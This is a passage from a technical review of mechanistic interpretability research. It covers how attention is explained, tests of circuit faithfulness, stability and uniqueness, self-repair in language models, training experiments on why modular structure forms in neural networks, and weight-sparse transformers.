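For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the relevant heads searched both for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When Harish Kamath and his colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to remove it in between 3% and 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated, as GPT-2's backup name movers did. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to whichever option had "correct answer" features, and moving those features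 to another option changed the model's choice. Because of error terms, the team could not fully explain how the model identified the correct answer.

The method also produced a result that contradicted one of the team's expectations. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. There were no clear signs that the model first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had first calculated the sum.

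Explaining a token's attention score does not fully explain why a head attends to it, because attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to one token mainly because the others had low scores, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such cases by hand.

Franco and Crovella (2025) try to simplify the problem in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* by looking for the small subspaces through which earlier components cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among a few interpretable subspaces, and measures how much of each score those subspaces leave unexplained.

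*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model by training it further so that each token attends to fewer others. Across ten attribution graphs, the modified model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. However, these simpler circuits were found in the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

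Researchers have extended attribution graphs to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma 3. Computing the graph for one simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on a single high-end processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in an image generator, but it still treats attention as fixed and leaves for future work why the model attends where it does.

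## Tests of whether reported circuits are faithful, stable and unique

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the model's score, and most published circuits are reported with a similar measure. The figure depends partly on how researchers measure it. Even when a circuit scores well, replacing a few of the prompts can lead researchers to a different circuit, and several other circuits may score equally well on the same prompts.

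### How the method of ablation changes the score

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activity outside it. They can replace whole components or single connections, and the replacement values can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from one corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that no two had made all the same choices.

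Joseph Miller and his co-authors then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang's team had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses those heads. When Miller's team replaced individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, although this version best represents what Wang's team had claimed. The score fell when they used values from single prompts instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

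A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if one calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A circuit can therefore match a model on average without matching it on any prompt. For the indirect-object circuit, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

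Even when a model's algorithm is known, which connections belong to its circuit can depend on how they are tested. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers made by Tracr, a program that converts a written algorithm into weights. One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with values from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, and the model fails. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used values from other inputs, but judged them against the circuit that zeros would give, and none recovered it completely. When Miller's team used the same kind of replacement for the searches and the reference circuit, and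 had every method test connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the components that lead GPT-2 to predict a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it isolates the choice between names. A faithfulness score is informative only about the task that the ablation defines.

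### Statistical tests and a shared benchmark

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what an ideal circuit, or a random one, would achieve. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three strict tests. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to score higher on a randomly chosen example. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. Removing any edge from the circuit should change the score more than removing a useless edge that the researchers added at random.

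They tested two Tracr circuits and four circuits previously found in trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary edges |
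|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very demanding. It counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, so a circuit that scored 3.5 whenever the model scored 3.56 would fail. The failures on unnecessary edges are more serious. Claudia Shi and her colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Wang's team had found that every head in the indirect-object circuit had some effect, but that doesn't mean all of a head's connections are needed.

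The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their scores are not due to luck. But when the researchers used values from corrupted prompts, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. They concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit.

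*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares circuit search methods on the same tasks and models and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components from which to build them, and each method's score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This score favors methods that find small, faithful circuits, and researchers can't raise it by reporting only the size at which their method does best. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but a private one determines the rankings.

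*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. Combining the results of several methods was particularly effective at finding circuits, as was filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. A common procedure makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't determine which ablation is right for a given question.

### Circuits that change with the data

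The circuit researchers find can depend on which examples of a behaviour they use to search for it. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method, changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the components that survive such changes. In their image experiments, they delete each example with 60% probability, run an ordinary search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if they can be 99.9% confident that the search would select it in more than 95% of such subsamples. If the results vary too much between subsamples, they make no decision about the component and leave it out.

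The guarantee comes from counting how many subsamples an edit can affect. Suppose someone swaps one photograph for another. The 60% of subsamples that omit it are unaffected. At worst, the swap reverses the decision in the other 40%, so a component that was in 95% of subsamples is still in at least 55%. In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ the threshold, the number of edits covered is the largest whole number r for which:

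pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit, because 0.6 is more than 0.55 but 0.6² is only 0.36. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would cover 59 edits, the most that Alaa Anani and her colleagues report, but it requires a large dataset. They describe certified components as provably unchanged by these edits, but the calculation above guarantees only that a majority of subsamples still include the component. If 55% of subsamples include it, a new run with the same threshold could leave it undecided.

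On three language tasks, the certified circuits in GPT-2 small kept 100% accuracy with 38 to 75% fewer edges than the ordinary circuits needed. In an image network, the certified circuit for digital watches kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped others that respond mainly to hands and wrists. The extra computation is modest, about 2.4 times that of a single search.

The accuracy figures for images need more caution. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles would score 100% if it labelled every picture "crocodile". Even if these circuits do capture the concept, they are not faithful to the network,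 because they are usually right on pictures that it nearly always gets wrong.

### One task or several

A circuit can be stable because its dataset always contains the same mixture of mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such mixtures. One mixture combined simple addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which list the object in each of several boxes and require the model to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

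| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although the circuits from the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts. It is mostly a combination of those two circuits: about 28% of its edges were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who checked only its faithfulness could mistake it for a single mechanism. Certification would probably not reveal the problem, since random subsamples of a mixed dataset are usually mixed too.

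Daking Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the grammar, the number of people or the kind of content, but not what the model had to work out. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 pairs neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in a list, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

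The seven pairs are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. A one-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. Even in the seven pairs, the circuits shared many edges, with a median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions.

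Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their program groups prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, without knowing the prompt's task or variant. It completely separated different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants, though random grouping produced some separation in two. For the other pairs, the program was not consistently better than random grouping, so Rai and colleagues treat its groups as hypotheses.

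A circuit is therefore specific, at least initially, to a dataset and an ablation method. Certification can show that it doesn't depend on a few particular examples. To claim that it is the circuit for a task, researchers also need to show that it works on varied versions of that task.

### Several explanations of one network

Even with the data and the ablation fixed, there may be more than one correct answer. The XOR network from the first section computes h1 − 2·h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). A second network does the same job differently:

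XOR output = g1 + g2, where g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | g1 | g2 | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first network counts the active inputs and cancels the result when there are two. The second has one unit for "only x1" and another for "only x2". Their outputs match on all four inputs, but removing h1 from the first network causes three errors, while removing g1 from the second causes one, on (1,0). Their outputs can also differ on other inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0.

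A single circuit can have several interpretations too. In the first network, h1 can be read as OR, because it is active whenever at least one input is on, and h2 as AND. The output then fits both "h1 and not h2" and "exactly one of h1 and h2". These rules disagree only when h2 is active and h1 isn't, which never happens in normal operation. An experimenter could force that state by setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1. The output would be −2, which fits the first rule better if negative values count as "off".

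In another 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues counted every such alternative in a small network trained on XOR. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a system of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like an algorithm's steps. Several algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

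Many of these alternatives may differ in trivial ways, and larger networks might constrain the possibilities more. But in 2026 Xi Chen and colleagues showed that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in a language model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always matter, because an explanation can be useful if it predicts what a network will do and how to change it. Identifying which algorithm the network uses requires stricter criteria, such as the forced state in the XOR example.

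It would also help to have a standard way to decide whether two circuits are evidence for the same mechanism. *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes describing each circuit by what its components do and by structural rules that don't depend on the model's size. For example, these descriptions distinguish between tasks in which attention heads copy information and tasks in which MLP layers bind it together.

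### Backup components and self-repair

One network can contain both XOR mechanisms, for example if its output is the larger of h1 − 2·h2 and g1 + g2. The two values are equal on all four inputs, so removing either mechanism does not change the output, but removing both leaves it at 0. Wang's completeness test was designed to detect such duplicates.

When Wang's team removed the name mover heads from GPT-2, backup heads took over their role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar response when language models recall facts. Knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another, which partly compensated for the loss.

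Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on ordinary text. They calculated each head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, then replaced that output with one from unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

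Some of this self-repair comes from normalization rather than backup components. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For example, suppose a head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's logit of 15. If removing the head amplifies the rest by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda estimate very roughly that this effect accounts for 30% of self-repair.

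Another cause is that some neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often produced much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also found that GPT-2's "backup" heads copy names in some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. In the indirect-object task, they do so if they receive the input that the main name movers normally get. One explanation is that a model improves its prediction step by step, with several heads able to do the same job, and that the first to do it signals that the job is done. This would not apply to every head, since induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way.

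Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a component contributes. It causes less trouble when researchers are deciding which components belong in a circuit, because the most important ones usually stand out even after partial repair. Researchers are more likely to misjudge components near the cut-off, or those whose loss the model fully compensates for. Rushing and Nanda suggest patching individual paths instead of whole components, or holding the scaling of the stream fixed during an ablation.

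### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Checking every possible circuit would reveal backups and alternatives, but it is impossible in practice. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible subsets. A cleverer method might not need to check them all, since many problems with a huge number of possible answers can be solved without checking each one.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many circuit searches are intractable, including searches for the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case of these searches in a reasonable time. Settling for an approximate answer does not necessarily help. In an earlier conference talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist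 approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that the difficulty remains even if researchers overcome their other obstacles, and that no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate solution.

These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Some less ambitious searches are also provably feasible. Suppose a program lists a model's 1,000 components in any order and removes them one by one. The full model answers a prompt correctly and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must make the answer wrong. The program can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the list. The result is a circuit that works and contains at least one component it can't work without, although others may be unnecessary.

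Practical methods similarly give up guarantees: they can find a good circuit quickly but can't guarantee that it is the smallest or the only one. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of places in the model that researchers want to include, so whether it needs less computation than EAP-IG depends on that number. Once researchers have a circuit, they can sometimes prove things about it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to guarantee that a circuit stays faithful when its inputs change slightly, but the need for exact verification has so far restricted this to small image models.

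## Training experiments on what makes modules form

To find out why networks develop the structure they have, researchers train or evolve many networks that differ in one condition, such as whether connections are penalized, and compare the results. Methods for finding modules and circuits can't reveal these causes because they start from a finished network.

### Goals that change

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to design logic circuits. In each generation, a program kept the circuits that came closest to the right answers and made altered copies of them. One goal was to compute:

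(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

When this goal stayed the same throughout, evolution found circuits that worked but had tangled wiring. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a second:

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

These circuits became modular, with a separate part for each XOR and another to combine their outputs. Kashtan and Alon saw the same effect in small neural networks that recognised patterns on the two sides of an image.

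The two goals require different answers on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but a circuit that computes the XORs separately can switch goals by changing only its last step. A circuit without this separation may need changes in many places. The advantage depends on the goals sharing sub-problems, since otherwise no part of the circuit could be reused when the goal changes.

Researchers can also vary a network's goals during training by introducing tasks one after another. In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on a single cognitive task, on several at once, or on several in sequence. Networks that learned several tasks were more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Networks that learned tasks in sequence were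 the most modular, and they also performed better than the others after the researchers removed some of their connections.

An earlier experiment by two members of the team adds detail on the role of capacity. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, used the 20 tasks that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had designed, and calculated modularity Q from the recurrent weights. Q rose with the number of tasks in networks of 25 or 16 neurons, which had difficulty learning all the tasks, but had no clear relationship to that number in networks of 64 neurons.

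Wu and Gu also compared networks of 84 neurons that had 800 connections from the start with networks that began with none and gained ten after every 500 batches of training until they reached 800. The growing networks became more modular under all three wiring rules they tried. A network's structure can therefore depend on how its connections grow as well as on the order of its tasks. Wu and Gu did not test whether the groups had separate functions.

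### Connections that cost something

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson proposed a simpler cause of modularity in 2013. An animal has to build and maintain every connection in its brain, so evolution should favour networks with less wiring whether or not the environment changes. They evolved small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and output whether the left four and the right four both contained an object. When the goal stayed fixed, networks selected only for correct answers had a typical modularity score (Q) of 0.18, while those selected for both correct answers and less wiring had a typical score of 0.42. The second group also adapted faster when the researchers changed the goal.

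A network can evaluate each half of the image separately and needs to combine only the two results. Most connections between the halves are therefore unnecessary, and a penalty on wiring tends to remove them. Kashtan and Alon's networks became modular because modular ones could adapt to the next goal, whereas Clune's became modular because the penalty favored fewer connections, and their ability to adapt was a side effect.

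### Networks in physical space

In a brain, the material and energy a connection needs also depend on its length. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues gave each of 100 recurrent neurons a position in a three-dimensional box and trained the network to remember a goal and then choose the step that led towards it. During training, they penalised strong connections between distant neurons. In their control networks, they penalised connection strength regardless of distance.

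The spatial networks became more modular than the controls. They also developed "small-world" wiring, in which neurons mostly connect to their neighbours but a signal can still reach any other neuron in a few steps. Neurons with similar functions ended up near each other, although individual neurons still had mixed selectivity.

*Growing Brains* (2023) applies a similar penalty to recurrent networks that learn sets of related tasks. Training also swaps the positions of neurons when that would shorten the wiring. Each neuron keeps its connections, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes. Neurons with similar functions became neighbours and connected to each other. The networks also balanced accuracy against sparsity better than networks trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty or none.

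Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of distance. Achterberg and colleagues' penalty also depended on how easily signals could travel between two neurons through the rest of the network, and *Growing Brains* relied on swapping neurons' positions. It is unclear whether a penalty on connection length alone would produce modules.

### Structure without specialisation

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman divided a network into groups in advance and tested whether this led the groups to take on separate functions. The network in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* has two groups of 25 recurrent neurons, and each group receives one of two handwritten digits. The network has to identify one of the digits, and which one depends on whether the two have the same parity (both odd or both even). An efficient solution is for each group to recognise its own digit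 and send the other group only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

Every neuron connects to all the others in its group, and the researchers choose the fraction p of possible connections between groups that exist. If a group has n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the groups and 2pn² between them. The share inside is therefore 1/(1 + p), and the share expected by chance is 1/2, which gives:

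Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2

| Connections in each direction, out of 625 | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They tested how well a small added network could identify each digit from one group's activity, removed a group, and checked whether a group's activity stayed similar when only the other group's digit changed. All three measures indicated weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only near Q's maximum of 0.5. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) describes an earlier version with 100 neurons per group, in which two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49.

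The table suggests why. Reducing 69 connections to one raises Q by only about 0.1, but it greatly reduces how much information can pass between the groups. Dozens of connections can carry much more than one bit, so each group can learn about both digits. This also fits the results on branch specialisation, because AlexNet's two early branches specialised and had no connections between them.

Béna and Goodman then looked for conditions that made specialisation more likely:

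- **Separable inputs.** The groups specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because each digit then provided information about the other. They specialised more when they received different sets of letters.
- **Scarce resources.** When each group saw only its own digit, the number of connections between groups mattered most. When both groups saw both digits, the size of the groups mattered most, and they specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both digits.
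- **Suitable pathways.** Separate inputs, a shared output and a narrow layer just before the output all increased specialisation. When each group had its own output, one of them often took over the decisions and had to recognise both digits.

The effect of scarcity agrees with what Wu and Gu found when they gave small networks many tasks.

Specialisation also changed while a network processed a pair of digits. Groups with many connections between them lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, a group whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other one. A measurement at one moment can therefore misrepresent what a group does.

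Béna and Goodman tested only two groups on one simple kind of task, so their results don't show how often clusters in a connectome lack separate functions.

### Sparsity penalties

A sparsity penalty pushes a network's weights toward zero without specifying where modules should form. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested whether such a penalty is enough to separate functions. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to apply five rules to the same pair of seven-digit binary inputs, a and b. The rules were a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), and each had its own set of outputs.

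After training, Bowen Shi and his colleagues estimated how important each weight was for each rule, by silencing weights one at a time or by a faster approximation based on gradients. They then measured how far each weight's importance was concentrated on one rule. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of its importance that belong to the five rules, its score is:

score = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

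A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. A block's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more. The calculation counts a weight's importance for a rule only if the weight ranks in the top quarter for that rule, so the scores depend partly on this cut-off.

Without a penalty, the median scores of the three hidden-layer blocks at the end of training were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With a penalty of strength 5, the deepest block reached 0.883, while the first remained largely shared between rules. The deepest block's score was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data and kept rising until training ended at 5,000. Doubling the penalty strength to 10 gave a similar final score of 0.874.

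Separate outputs may explain some of this difference between layers, since weights near the outputs can more easily serve a single rule. Csordás and colleagues had found that the placement of inputs and outputs affects whether tasks share weights. But the networks without a penalty had the same outputs, so the outputs alone can't explain the high scores.

The researchers also kept only the weights that were important for one rule and silenced the rest. The resulting subnetwork kept much of the full network's accuracy on its own rule and did worse on the others. The same was true with logical rules, with pictures of digits, and in a small transformer. But the separation was only partial. In a related experiment, they made one rule count five times as much as the others during training, and measured a subnetwork's accuracy as a fraction of the full network's. When the favoured rule was ab or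 a(a + b), this fraction was about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on the subnetwork's own rule than its average on the other four. The gap was much smaller when the favoured rule was a² or b². A concentrated score therefore doesn't mean that the rules are independent.

### Why the form of the penalty matters

The networks above used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight. The more common L2 penalty is proportional to the square of each weight. With an L2 penalty of the same strength, the subnetworks were much larger and less accurate, and the deeper blocks were less specialised.

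An example with two hidden neurons shows how the penalties differ. Suppose that the neurons have to pass two quantities, a and b, to two outputs. If one neuron carries a and the other carries b, the outputs need two weights of 1. Alternatively, the neurons could carry these mixtures:

n1 = (a + b)/√2

n2 = (a − b)/√2

Recovering a and b now takes four weights, each with an absolute size of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

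| Arrangement | L1 cost of the output weights | L2 cost of the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| Mixed | 4 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83 | 4 × ½ = 2 |

Mixing increases the L1 penalty but leaves the L2 penalty unchanged. L1 also pushes small weights towards zero at a constant rate, while the push from L2 weakens as a weight shrinks. Shi's team argue mathematically that training with L1 can find the right connections for each task, but their argument assumes that the network is approximately linear and that the tasks use sufficiently distinct features.

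### Reusing the parts

Because a(a + b) combines simpler rules, the researchers could test whether the subnetworks for those rules were reusable. In one arrangement, they ran the addition subnetwork on a and b, rounded its outputs to zeros and ones, and passed the result to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. In the other, they calculated a² and ab separately and passed both to the addition subnetwork. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b) without any retraining of weights.

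Recombination also worked without the sparsity penalty, though the subnetworks were considerably larger. The researchers chose how to arrange the subnetworks and connected them themselves. Csordás and colleagues had found that their networks often didn't reuse a computation without such help.

### Noise that grows with activity

Biological neurons are usually noisier when they fire more strongly. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether such noise could make networks modular. They gave a network four inputs and four outputs and trained each output to compute a different function of one input. The ideal solution has four separate channels, but a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons can also mix the inputs and separate them later.

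Daoyuan Qian and his colleagues added random noise to each hidden neuron's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, the noise had the same variance at every level of activity and the network remained mixed. The weights formed four clear clusters when α was 2 and when it was 1, the value in the simplest model of noise in real neurons.

They traced the difference to how noise reaches the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the average squared error that the noise adds is:

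added error = σ² × sum of w²|h|^α over the output weights

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, w is an output weight, and h is the activity of the neuron that weight comes from. When α is 0, the sum no longer depends on activity and is just an L2 penalty, which doesn't favour separate channels. This agrees with the poor results that Shi, Ouyang and Qian obtained with L2 in a different network and task.

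When α is above 0, the cost also depends on activity, but this isn't always enough to make modules form. In the two-neuron example, let a be 3, b be 1 and α be 2. The separate arrangement costs 3² + 1² = 10 (times σ²). The mixed one has squared activities of 8 and 2, so it also costs 10. Qian and colleagues likewise found that a linear network with this noise did not form modules. Modules formed only with nonlinear neurons, and ReLU worked better than functions whose output levels off, such as tanh. This fits with *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, in which Driscoll and her colleagues found clusters when activity had to be positive.

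The noise from dropout also grows with activity, because silencing a very active neuron changes the signal more than silencing a quiet one. This may be partly why the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout were more clustered, though they did not design their experiments to test this.

More noise made Qian's networks more modular but less accurate. Adding the formula to the training objective as a penalty avoids the randomness, but the training data the networks needed still grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs. Modules can be useful even when they are hard to learn, since networks that were already modular when training began performed better with noise and with unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

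### Competition between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide a layer of an image classifier into modules and let only the most active one respond to each image. Training rewards the network for making one module clearly the most active on each image, and for using all the modules about equally across images. These rewards don't depend on what the images show, so the network has to learn how to divide the images among the modules.

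Baptiste Rossigneux and Karim Haroun measured how much the choice of module revealed about an image's class, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39 for four modules. The competing modules scored 0.649 on photographs from 100 classes. An ordinary network, which they divided into four blocks for comparison, scored 0.036. A network trained to concentrate its weights inside the modules scored only 0.049, which is further evidence that structure doesn't guarantee specialisation. The network with competing modules was 57.8% accurate, close to the ordinary network's 58.8%.

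Removing modules gave a less consistent result. The researchers assigned each class to the module that was usually most active for it, then removed each module and compared the drop in accuracy on its own classes with the drop on all the others.

| Network | Extra loss on a module's own classes, second fully connected layer | The same, third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |
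| Concentrated weights | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Ordinary | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |

In the second layer, competition barely increased the gap. Even an arbitrary block of an ordinary network can seem specialised in this test, probably because removing the most active block for a class tends to hurt that class more. The third layer gives better evidence for competition. The networks with concentrated weights had large gaps, but one or two of their modules accounted for most of the classes.

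Competition worked best in later layers. In single training runs, applying it to the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, while applying it to the second or third slightly increased accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun think early features are too general to divide between modules. The networks with sparsity penalties had a similar pattern, with shared early layers and specialised later ones.

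### Small networks and divisible tasks

Nearly all these networks are small. The recurrent networks had 100 neurons or fewer in most of the experiments, and the largest layers in the sparsity experiments had 300. Rossigneux and Haroun also tested two standard image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, and competition again made the choice of module informative about an image's class. Both models are far smaller than a modern language model. A cause that matters in a network of 16 neurons, such as a shortage of capacity, could be weaker or take a different form in a network with billions of weights.

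The researchers also chose tasks they already knew how to divide into parts, such as two halves of an image, two digits or five rules with separate outputs. Nobody knows in advance how ordinary language should be divided, so it is harder to say what a modular solution would look like. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large language models are a useful test of whether good performance alone can produce modules, because they face no metabolic constraints. Researchers have also trained sparse language models, but mainly to make their circuits easier to understand.

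## Making weights readable: sparse training and parameter decomposition

Most methods for finding circuits in language models explain what happens on particular prompts. An explanation of the weights could cover every input, because the weights don't change from one input to the next. But in an ordinary model, superposition gives many weights several unrelated meanings. Researchers have tried to get around this either by training models with so few connections that people can read them or by dividing an ordinary trained model's weights into simpler parts.

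### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If they kept two weights in a matrix of four, 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 would become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights. The models started with all their weights, and the number kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

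Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates. Individual coordinates are also more likely to be meaningful, because the stream can no longer be rotated freely. Almost any rotation would turn zero weights into nonzero ones.

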